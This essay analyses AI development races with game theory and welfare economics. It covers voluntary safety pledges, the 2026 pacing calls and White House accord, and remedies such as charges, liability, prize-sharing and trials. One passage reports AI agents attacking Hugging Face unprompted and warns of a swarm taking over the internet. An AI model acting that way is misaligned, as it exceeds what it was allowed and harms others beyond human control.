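An earlier paper by Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (2022), models a race in which developers can either go their own way or enter a binding agreement to act safely. The other developers or an institution punish only those who sign the agreement and then break it. Punishing every developer that takes risks can do harm, because in some races the risk is worth taking for society. Han and his co-authors find that voluntary agreements with penalties avoid this problem and lead to good outcomes across the short races they consider.

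In the two-developer example, such a pledge should take effect only once both developers have signed, so that neither slows down alone. The penalty for cheating must be more than the 0.031 a round that a cheat would gain. With both features, a developer loses nothing by signing first. But somebody still has to measure the developers' speeds and collect the penalty.

### The calls to pace AI in 2026

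In July 2026, before their chief executives spoke up, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. According to Vanderpool, the statement referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories were describing an equilibrium in which no company would slow down on its own.

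Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for acting then. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
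2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei called that step the key to verifying any promise about pace. Constantin reports that OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

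In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, evaluators like these could shorten the lag, provided that rivals learn the evaluators' findings, but they wouldn't impose penalties. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banking supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is weaker where pacing is an equilibrium, because retaliation by rivals could partly substitute for a fine.

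### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signed text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It sets out four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys the most advanced models:

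- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

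Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but leaves open turning its measures into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

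The accord has almost none of the features needed to restrain a race in the models. It sets no limit on speed, so, as Gan points out, it leaves the race as it was. A company that breaks its word faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. The audits test whether controls work, and the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals still can't tell how advanced its unreleased models are. Developers that didn't sign, including all those in China, are free to continue as before. The regular meetings may be the most useful part, because they give the companies repeated contact and a place to work out a stronger agreement.

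By early December, Amodei had published a second essay asking for more. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a limit on how fast AI may improve itself among that essay's proposed principles for legislation.

### What the calls reveal, and whom they serve

If the calls for a common limit are sincere, the companies aren't in a deadlock, but they could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that he thinks slowing down alone would sacrifice it. But a company in a stag hunt would also refuse to slow down until it was confident that its rivals would too. The companies' behavior would be clearer evidence once they could lawfully coordinate and see one another's progress. If they then slowed down without the threat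 of penalties, that would point to a stag hunt, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing.

Critics doubt that developers' calls for pacing are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, and adds in his newsletter that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay its sale of shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the wish for pacing may be sincere but thinks pacing would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. The share sale is weak evidence of insincerity, because a developer that wants a common limit will keep raising money to compete until one exists. The other suspicions are reasonable, since a leader has an interest in stopping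 the race while it is ahead.

But self-interest doesn't determine whether a limit would be an improvement. The values below are for the illustration with a hazard of 10 percent, when one firm is at the safety threshold and the other is a year of full-speed development behind. They are measured in years of the profit that each firm would earn now if the follower were level with the leader.

| | Leader | Follower |
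|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| **Both slow down and the gap stays the same** | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| **The leader waits for the follower, then both pace** | 10.2 | 9.7 |

Freezing the gap benefits the leader most, as the critics would expect, but the follower also does better than it would in a race. The last row shows Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which the leader lets its rival catch up. How a proposal treats the follower is therefore a better guide to whom it serves than its author's motives are. A leader that will accept only a frozen gap is asking for more than safety requires.

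The table leaves out the firms that might have entered the market and the customers who would wait longer for better products. The critics have most reason to worry about these two groups, and even a sincere agreement among the companies gives neither of them a say.

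## Testing whether an intervention improves on the race

A government may be able to restrain developers who can't restrain themselves, but the fact that a better outcome exists in theory doesn't show that any government can produce it. Developers will respond to a new rule in whatever way benefits them most, so an analyst has to work out the equilibrium that would follow, subtract the cost of administering the rule, and compare the result with the equilibrium of the race.

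### Comparing the race with a real alternative

In 1969 the American economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach to policy, in which economists compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one and treat any gap as a reason to intervene. He wanted them to compare real arrangements with one another instead. Coase had made a similar complaint in 1964, writing that people choose between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures" and that economists had a category for market failure but none for government failure.

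A government failure occurs when an intervention produces a worse outcome than another available policy, including doing nothing. Pigou warned of ignorance and outside pressure, and regulators may also have to answer to politicians who want quick results.

A regulator that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is can make both developers worse off by intervening. Suppose it limits both developers in the two-developer example to speed 1/2. If the chance of disaster equals the average of their speeds, the limit raises each developer's payoff from 0.222 to 0.25. But if the chance of disaster is only 40 percent of the average speed, both developers would have gone at full speed and received 0.6 each, and the limit cuts this to 0.4. If only the developers count, the regulator should impose the limit only if it is at least 88 percent sure that the technology is the more dangerous kind. If a disaster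 also causes the public a loss of 1, being 47 percent sure is enough.

Correcting one problem can also make matters worse when another remains. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one condition for an ideal outcome, meeting all the others may not be the best policy. In the earlier variant where each developer also learns from its rival's research, a regulator who corrected only for the danger would slow both developers from 2/3 to 1/2. Each would be worse off because it would lose more from slower research than it gained in safety.

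### What American regulators have to show

American federal agencies have had to justify their rules in roughly these terms for decades. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, directs them to issue only regulations that the law requires, that help to interpret the law, or that meet a "compelling need", such as "material failures of private markets". According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA 2010), Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to regulators, discusses three kinds of market failure: externalities, market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information.

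An agency makes its case for a regulation in a regulatory impact analysis. According to a guide from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the agency uses the analysis to explain why the regulation is needed, assess alternatives and compare benefits with costs. Under the circular, agencies should measure these benefits and costs against a forecast of what would happen without the rule. For a race, that forecast is its equilibrium.

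This test is looser than Pareto's, because a rule can pass if its total benefits justify its costs, even if some people lose. An agency can also cite a "compelling public need" other than market failure, such as fairness or privacy. The Cato Institute's *Planners Paradox*, a 2003 commentary on a draft of the circular, objected to the draft's weaker grounds for regulation. Earlier guidelines had required agencies to explain the market failure and why it needed a federal solution. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a US Department of Transportation guide, quotes a warning that the ratio of benefits to costs can mislead. The price of anarchy can mislead in the same way.

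The budget office replaced the 2003 circular with a new version in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. President Trump then ordered the office to revoke it and reinstate the old one (White House, 2025), which the office did in February 2025. A federal agency that wanted to regulate an AI race would therefore start from the 2003 text. The same order requires agencies to look for ten existing rules to eliminate for each new one, whether or not the new rule would improve on the race.

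### Three interventions in the two-developer example

Suppose a government can control only developer 1, perhaps because developer 2 is in another country. It limits developer 1 to speed 1/2. Developer 2's best speed is then 3/4, up from 2/3. The chance of disaster falls from 66.7 to 62.5 percent, a quarter of the drop if developer 2 also slowed to 1/2. The limit raises the developers' combined payoff and makes the public safer, but it isn't a Pareto improvement, because developer 1's payoff falls from 0.222 to 0.188.

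A stricter limit reduces the chance of disaster only a little more. If developer 1's limit is c, the chance of disaster is 1/2 + c/4. Even a complete ban on developer 1 leaves it at 50 percent, because developer 2 then goes at full speed. A government that cared only about its own developer would commit developer 1 to full speed if it could. Developer 2 would then drop back to 1/2 and developer 1 would earn 0.25, but the chance of disaster would rise to 75 percent. A government that also counts its own public will prefer a one-sided limit only if the harm to that public from a disaster would exceed 2/3.

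Now suppose the government can reach both developers and charges each of them 0.25 per unit of speed. This is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that one party's choice does to others. (At a common speed of 1/2, a developer that speeds up by a small amount costs its rival a quarter of that amount.) Developer 1's payoff becomes

u₁ = x₁ × [1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2] − 0.25x₁,

and both developers choose speed 1/2. Each earns 0.25, pays 0.125 and keeps 0.125. They have reached their joint optimum, yet both are worse off than in the race.

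The government has the missing money and can return it. If it pays each developer a fixed 0.125 regardless of speed, both still choose a speed of 1/2 and each ends up with 0.25.

| | Speeds | Chance of disaster | Developer 1's payoff | Developer 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 2/3, 2/3 | 67 percent | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| **Limit on developer 1 only** | 1/2, 3/4 | 62.5 percent | 0.188 | 0.281 |
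| **Charge on developer 1 only, with a fixed rebate** | 1/3, 5/6 | 58 percent | 0.139 | 0.347 |
| **Charge on both** | 1/2, 1/2 | 50 percent | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| **Charge on both, with a fixed rebate** | 1/2, 1/2 | 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rebate has to be a fixed amount. If the government divides whatever it collects equally between the developers, one that speeds up gets half of its extra charge back. The charge is then half as strong, and both developers go at a speed of 0.583. The government would have to double the charge to 0.5 to bring both speeds back to 1/2.

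### Rules that require too much safety

Forcing developers to be careful does harm if the risk was worth taking. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, work out when this happens. In their model, a safe developer advances one step a round, and an unsafe one advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a prize, and developers that finish together share it. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

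In a short race, the prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the pair when

p > 1 − 1/s.

But safe development spreads by imitation only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 arises because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the results are:

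| Chance that an unsafe developer loses everything | Better for the developers | What spreads by imitation | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 33 percent** | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| **33 to 78 percent** | Safe | Unsafe | Beneficial |
| **Above 78 percent** | Safe | Safe | None |

At 20 percent, for example, two unsafe developers earn 1.2 times as much as two safe ones, so a safety requirement would cut their earnings by a sixth.

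In long races, earnings along the way matter more than the prize. In the paper's main illustration, each developer's share of a round's earnings is 2 and safety costs 1. If nobody catches unsafe developers, the pair earns more by being safe only when p is above 50 percent. Han and colleagues find that safe developers often prevail in long races, sometimes where taking risks would earn everyone more. In those cases, a regulator who wanted to raise the developers' earnings would have to encourage risk-taking.

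Welfare in this model means the developers' average payoff, so "over-regulation" means more safety than suits the developers, though the public might still want it. The finding that rules have no effect above 78 percent also depends on developers imitating each other. If both are unsafe, one that switches to safety alone will lose the race, so two firms that instead calculate their best responses could both stay unsafe, and a safety rule would help them.

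*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can penalise an unsafe rival by slowing it down or reward a safe one by speeding it up. Either action reduces their own speed. If the penalty is heavy enough to bring both sides to a halt, safety spreads in short races whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, which is exactly when developers are better off with safety. Under other conditions, penalties can suppress risks worth taking. Rewards avoid this problem in several of the paper's scenarios.

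### Rules that make products less safe

A weak safety rule can even reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers such as hospitals. The builder moves first, and the two share the revenue. To simplify the model, suppose revenue equals the product's final level of safety, each firm gets half, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

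| Rule | Safety added by the builder | Safety added by the specialist | Final safety | Builder's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| **The specialist must reach 0.4** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| **The builder must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the final level of safety is 0.5. A requirement of 0.4 lowers it, because the builder then knows that the specialist will have to make up any shortfall, and stops adding safety itself. Any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

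The last rule doubles safety and benefits both firms. Each firm would like the other to add more safety, because it would receive half of the resulting revenue without paying the cost. Rules that bind both firms let each invest knowing that the other will too. Laufer and colleagues prove that both kinds of result occur in a broad class of games with costs of this type.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, doesn't find the backfiring effect. In Tsoy's model, several competing firms use one provider's AI system and bear the cost of its accidents. A safety requirement below the level the firms would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces safety. One likely reason is that each firm bargains with the provider over the price of access. A provider that neglects safety leaves its customers with more safety work, so they pay it less. In Laufer and colleagues'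 model, the builder's share of the revenue is fixed, so the builder loses nothing by leaving that work to the specialist.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer product lowers a firm's costs and helps it win business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little because it captures only part of the benefit. Strict rules reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it applies better to faulty customer-service chatbots than to a race that might end in a shared disaster.

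### Liability and prize-sharing

Some remedies change what developers gain or lose by going first, rather than limiting what they may do through rules on speed and safety. In the earlier numerical example from Tan's model, the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10, the technology works with probability 0.8, and each player loses 100 in a disaster. A player prefers leading to following once the technology is worth 12.5, but deploying it doesn't benefit the two players jointly until it is worth 62.5.

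Tan first considers making the leader pay a liability, M, if the technology fails. The value at which players start to race rises to

[I + (1 − π)M] / π,

where I is the cost of deployment and π the probability that the technology works. It reaches 62.5 when M is 200, twice what each player loses in the disaster. An ordinary Pigouvian charge would cover only the other player's loss of 100. The leader has to pay for its own loss as well because it expects to suffer that loss anyway if its rival deploys. If it could count on its rival to wait, a liability of 100 would be enough.

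No developer could pay the damages from a global catastrophe, and the worst kind would leave nobody alive to collect them. Tan therefore proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because this forfeit is certain, it can be much smaller than the liability. In the example, losing 40 for sure deters as strongly as a one-in-five chance of losing 200. But the remedy depends on how reliable the certificate is, and a developer that expects to dominate the world might give up the money and deploy anyway.

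Tan's other remedy guarantees the follower a share of the prize. A share of 40 percent also raises the racing threshold to 62.5. At that threshold both players break even, whereas under the liability each would expect to lose 20 unless the government returned what it collected.

The right share depends on how bad a disaster would be. If each player stood to lose 1,000, it would be about 49 percent. A share of 40 percent would leave players racing at 62.5, even though deployment would not benefit them jointly until 512.5. Tan suggests erring towards a larger share, since delay does limited harm and the harm from ruin may be unlimited. But if the players split the prize equally, each would rather let the other pay for deployment, so a safe and valuable technology might go unused for a long time.

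Another way to share the prize is a windfall clause, in which developers pledge, before anyone has won, to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this pledge to the race between teams that choose how much safety to give up. In the earlier example, the gap in capability is 0.2 and enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to its rival, is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives the leader 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If both teams pledge two thirds of the prize, and each considers a donation 20 percent as bad as a disaster, winning is worth so little more than losing that the leader can be fully safe without its rival overtaking it. The leader then gets 0.87 and the laggard 0.7.

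A closer race needs a larger pledge. If the gap were 0.05, the teams would have to give away about 92 percent of the prize. To persuade developers to join, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. Making sure the winner pays is harder, because a company with that much wealth and technology might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

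### A fee without a government

Charges and liability usually need an authority that can force developers to pay, and no such authority has power over every country. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a scheme that developers would join voluntarily. A broker would help laboratories share computing power, data and research, and would charge them a fee for each deal. The fee would equal the expected harm from the extra speed the deal makes possible, and the broker would spend the fees on making AI safer.

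Laboratories would use the broker if its fee were lower than both the cost of arranging a deal themselves and the value of the deal to them. Two laboratories that met through the broker might later deal directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko would exclude them from future deals, which is a strong threat if laboratories are few and expect to trade often.

The scheme works less well when the danger is great. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to two laboratories and raises the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points. If a disaster would do 100 in harm, the fee is 2 and the deal goes ahead. If it would do 1,000 in harm, the fee is 20 and the laboratories will refuse. Refusing is better than making this deal, but the broker then collects nothing for safety research and the race continues as before. A lower fee would attract them but wouldn't cover the expected harm.

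Research meant to improve safety may also make AI more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded work has this effect, the scheme fails however many deals the broker arranges. Under a stricter version of the calculation, expanding the scheme eventually becomes counterproductive if the research speeds up capabilities at all. Before funding a project, the broker would therefore have to measure how much it contributes to capabilities.

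### Developers who disagree about the danger

The effect of a charge or liability depends on what developers expect to lose, so it can fail if they are too optimistic. Suppose the two developers believe that the chance of disaster is 40 percent of their average speed, but it is equal to their average speed. They will go at full speed, and the charge of 0.25 won't slow them. A charge of 0.7 would be needed to bring them down to 1/2. A speed limit of 1/2 on both would work whatever they believed.

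Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator who can't observe a developer's beliefs. Suppose a product would cause harm valued at 100 if it failed. The regulator puts the chance of failure at 10 percent and the developer puts it at 2 percent. If the developer is liable for the harm, it expects to pay 2, while the regulator thinks the developer should expect to pay 10.

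A charge of 10 in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, would correct the decision to release the product but not the decision about how widely to test it. An optimistic developer expects a trial to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it overvalues the trial and exposes too many people to the product. To correct this with a charge, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes. If the regulator asked, the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it was.

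Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator itself decide whether to allow release or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it would use the results to approve or withdraw the product. They show that this produces the best outcome as judged by the regulator's beliefs, which is the standard they choose. Financial regulators already run such trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same.

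Their model has only one developer, so it doesn't show how a rival would respond. A developer held back by a trial might lose the race to a rival in another country, just as developer 1 loses ground under a one-sided limit. A trial also works only if it reveals the danger on a small scale and the harm stops when the regulator withdraws the product.

Better information about rivals can be risky, because a developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing, which leaves the loser better off.

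| Remedy | What it changes | What its designer needs to know | Main problem of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed limit** | The speeds open to developers | The best speed, and how fast each developer is going | Developers beyond its reach speed up |
| **Charge with a rebate** | The cost of speed | The harm from extra speed, and what developers believe about it | The same, and optimists ignore it |
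| **Liability or forfeit** | The cost of deploying first | The size and chance of a disaster, or a reliable safety test | Developers can't pay, or think the penalty worth paying |
| **Prize-sharing or windfall clause** | The gap between winning and losing | How strongly developers want to win, and how close the race is | The winner may refuse to share |
| **Broker's fee** | The cost of cooperation, and the money for safety research | The harm from each deal, and the effects of the research | Laboratories can stay away or deal directly |
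| **Trial before approval** | Who decides on release | What a limited trial can reveal | Developers release elsewhere |

### A checklist for analysts

Someone who proposes to intervene in a race should be able to complete these steps:

1. List the parties whose welfare counts, and work out each one's payoff in the race's equilibrium.
2. Describe an outcome that would be better for them, and explain what stops the developers from reaching it through their own agreements or voluntary commitments.
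3. State what the intervention would change, and which developers it could not reach.
4. Work out the equilibrium that would follow, allowing for the responses of rivals abroad, suppliers and firms that might enter the race.
5. Subtract the costs of inspection, enforcement and mistakes. If the intervention raises money, say who receives it.
6. Compare the result with doing nothing and with at least one milder intervention.
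7. Repeat the comparison with a smaller danger, more optimistic developers and weaker enforcement, and report where the answer changes.
8. Check each party's payoff as well as the total. If anyone is worse off than in the race, the intervention isn't a Pareto improvement, and the case for it needs transfers or a different standard.

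## When some party loses from the intervention

Almost any rule that slows a race will hurt somebody. A speed limit on AI development would cut some shareholders' profits, make customers wait for better products and put some engineers out of work. Hicks (1939) explains in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that an ordinary change in economic policy changes prices, which benefits people on one side of the market and harms those on the other. If every loser has a veto, hardly any reform can pass. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes the Pareto principle as generally offering no guidance on public policy. A race can therefore be Pareto-inefficient even though no available rule would be a Pareto improvement on it.

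### What a veto costs

In the two-developer example, when a disaster reduces the public's welfare by 1, the socially optimal speed is 1/4, but without payments the developers will not accept a common speed below 1/3. Their refusal to go slower does little harm here, since slowing from 2/3 to 1/3 achieves 96 percent of the possible gain in total welfare.

The developers' veto does more harm when a disaster is worse. If the public would lose 10, the best speed is zero, and stopping at a speed of 1/3 achieves only 54 percent of the possible gain. However much the public stands to lose, the veto keeps the chance of disaster at 33 percent or more.

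### Paying developers to slow down

Slowing from the race to 1/4 lowers the public's expected loss by 0.417 and the developers' combined payoff by 0.069. If the public pays the developers any total between those two amounts, split equally, everyone is better off than in the race. For example, if the public pays each developer 0.1, each developer ends up with 0.288 instead of 0.222, and the public's expected loss, including the payment, falls from 0.667 to 0.45.

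A government would probably have to raise the money through taxes, and many taxpayers would object to paying companies to stop endangering them. The calculation also treats the race as the starting point, as if the developers were entitled to it. Compared with a world without the technology, the developers gain 0.444 from the race and the public loses 0.667, so the developers couldn't compensate the public even by handing over all their gains. Paying developers also rewards them for having been reckless.

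Hicks did not think that losers should always receive compensation. He saw this as a question of distribution, where people's interests conflict and economists can offer no generally acceptable principle. One reason to refuse compensation is that the losers should have allowed for the risk. An AI company whose own chief executive has called for limits on speed could hardly claim that it did not foresee one. But Hicks warned that if governments always refused on this ground, the case for pursuing efficiency would be much weaker. In his view, reforms without compensation had left "a roll of victims" and discredited sound policies.

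Compensation also costs money to arrange. Schmitz and Zerbe point out in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* that these costs can turn a highly desirable project into a highly undesirable one. In the example, slowing from 2/3 to 1/3 requires no payment. If developers slow further, to 1/4, the public gains another 0.083 and the developers lose 0.069, a net gain of only 0.014. If delivering the compensation costs more than a fifth of the amount paid, stopping at 1/3 is better.

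### The Kaldor-Hicks test

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to compensate the losers. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* describes his example, the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which harmed English landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor argued that economists only had to show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the landowners and still be better off. He considered it a political question whether the landowners should actually be compensated. Hicks adopted the test, which is now named after both men.

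The slowdown to 1/4 passes, because the public could pay the developers 0.069 and keep 0.347. The main objection to the test is that it gives the losers no veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the gainers do pay, everyone gains and the Pareto test is enough. If they don't, it is little comfort to the losers that the gainers could have paid. Wight (2017), in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*, complains that most textbooks ignore the ethical difference between this kind of efficiency and Pareto's, which rests on voluntary exchanges that benefit both sides.

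Some losses may also be impossible to compensate. Klein (2010), in *Department of “Duh”*, quotes an argument that every proposal fails the test if even one person values autonomy too highly to accept any payment. In a large population, someone will probably refuse any payment for bearing a risk of catastrophe, and someone else will refuse any payment for accepting a ban on research.

### When the test contradicts itself

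The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the Kaldor-Hicks test. Suppose a race produces 12 units of AI services but leaves only 6 units of electricity for other purposes. Restraint produces 6 units of AI services and leaves 12 of electricity. A programmer values a unit of AI services at 2 and a unit of electricity at 1, while a farmer values them the other way round.

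| | Programmer | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 4 AI services (worth 8) | 8 AI services and 6 electricity (worth 20) |
| **Restraint** | 6 AI services and 8 electricity (worth 20) | 4 electricity (worth 8) |

Moving from the race to restraint hurts the farmer but passes the test. If the programmer gave the farmer all 8 units of electricity and 1 of AI services, the programmer would have 10 instead of 8, and the farmer 25 instead of 20. Moving from restraint to the race also passes. If the farmer gave the programmer all 8 units of AI services and 1 of electricity, the farmer would have 10 instead of 8, and the programmer 25 instead of 20.

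Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. In this case, that rule approves neither move. Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that a change could pass Scitovsky's test merely because it came with a favorable division of the goods. He wanted to compare every possible division before and after the change, which makes the test more reliable but means it gives no verdict in more cases.

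Reversals can't occur in the two-developer example, which measures everything in the same units. Feldman explains that sums of money are also consistent if relative prices stay the same. They generally aren't consistent if relative prices change and people buy more of whatever has become cheaper. A rule that delays one product by a few months probably changes prices too little to matter. But a race to build machines that could replace most workers might change nearly every price, so a sum of money is a poor guide to whether society gains from it.

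Scholars disagree about how much the Scitovsky paradox matters. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* quotes Markovits's claim that the paradox "invalidates the Kaldor-Hicks test". Schmitz and Zerbe reply that reversals can occur only in very limited circumstances. Feldman finds such tests "fundamentally disappointing" as theory, but accepts that policymakers must hope price changes are small and weigh gains against losses anyway.

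### Money and the rich

The test also tends to favour the rich, because they can offer more for what they want. Suppose the public in the two-developer example is so poor that it would pay only 0.1 to avoid a disaster, although it would suffer as much as before. Slowing to 0.25 is now worth 0.042 in money to the public and still costs the developers 0.069, so it fails the test. The speed that maximises the total in money is now 0.475 instead of 0.25.

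An analyst can correct for this by giving poorer people's money more weight. Counting each unit of the public's money as ten brings the best speed back to 1/4. But the analyst then has to say how much a unit of money matters to one person compared with another, which Kaldor and Hicks had hoped to avoid. Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set of weights to another, and added that equal weights were only one possible choice. The same objection applies to the unweighted sum, since an analyst who adds up money without weights is also judging whose losses matter. Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparisons between people and argues that economists can't deal with questions of distribution without them.

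### Should a wish to see a rival fail count?

The Pareto test takes people's preferences as given. Suppose that each developer in the example cares about its own earnings minus its rival's. Full speed is then the best choice whatever the rival does, so both developers go at full speed, disaster is certain and both earn nothing. Yet the race is efficient if only the developers count, because their satisfaction always adds up to zero. If we instead count only what each developer earns, the race is inefficient, because each would earn 0.25 if both went at speed 1/2.

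If the public is also counted, the race is inefficient even with the hostile preferences, because a common slowdown would help the public and leave the developers just as satisfied as before. But if each developer minded its rival's gains slightly more than it valued its own, both would dislike the slowdown. It would then no longer be a Pareto improvement, even if it could save the public from certain disaster.

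Several philosophers and economists would disregard preferences like these. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) discusses this practice, and *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews the arguments. The economist John Harsanyi would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get, because he considered counting them a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out could equally be undercounting, since it denies weight to something people care about. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting begs the question, but would still exclude external preferences because they are incompatible with equal concern for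 everyone.

A developer's reason for wanting its rival to fail affects whether the test should count that wish. A firm that would otherwise lose customers has a personal interest at stake, as does a country that fears attack. Only the hostility that remains after counting such interests might be excluded. Models that combine these interests and the remaining hostility into a single number for enmity can't separate them.

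Dworkin's broader rule would also exclude motives that many people admire. A developer might want a democracy to win the race because it thinks a democracy would treat other countries better. Another might accept lower profits to protect the public. Concern for the public made restraint better by the developers' own standards in the earlier case, where the race benefits developers and harms the public. Excluding that concern would make the race efficient for them again. Harsanyi's narrower exclusion of malice avoids this result.

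### People not yet born

Suppose a disaster would cost the living public 0.2 and later generations, who can't yet bargain, 1.8. The best speed is then zero. Stopping the race would cost the developers 0.444 but be worth only 0.133 to the living public, so the public would refuse to pay for it. Later generations would gain 1.2. The government could borrow to cover the difference and leave later generations the debt, as it does when it builds a dam. They would be better off, but they wouldn't have consented to the debt.

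A generation that benefits from a dangerous technology can compensate its descendants for the risk by leaving them more wealth, but a disaster that ended humanity would leave nobody to compensate. It would also prevent many people from ever existing, and the Pareto test ignores this if it counts only people who would exist either way. An analyst who thinks losing the whole future would be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive therefore needs a different test.

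### Grounds for acting on an efficient race

Suppose the developers agree on their joint optimum, 1/2. Without payments, no other common speed is a Pareto improvement, because a lower speed hurts the developers and a higher one hurts everybody. Every common speed from zero to 1/2 is efficient in this sense, so the test can't be used to choose between a complete ban and an even chance of disaster. If a government may act only on inefficient outcomes, it has to accept whichever of these speeds the developers prefer.

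One reason to intervene anyway is that the public never agreed to the risk. Chang quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that society may coerce people to prevent harm to others. A right against every imposed risk would forbid driving, so anyone who appeals to a right against imposed risk has to say how much risk is too much. A 50 percent chance of disaster would exceed any plausible limit.

Fairness is another reason, since at speed 1/2 the developers together can expect to gain 0.5 while the public can expect to lose 0.5. The philosopher John Rawls gave priority to the worst off. Applying a simple version of this idea to payoffs would mean banning the technology, because without payments the public is the worst-off party at every speed above zero. If the developers can pay the public, the best speed under the same principle is 1/4. The developers would pay 0.292 in total, leaving each developer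 and the public with a gain of 0.042.

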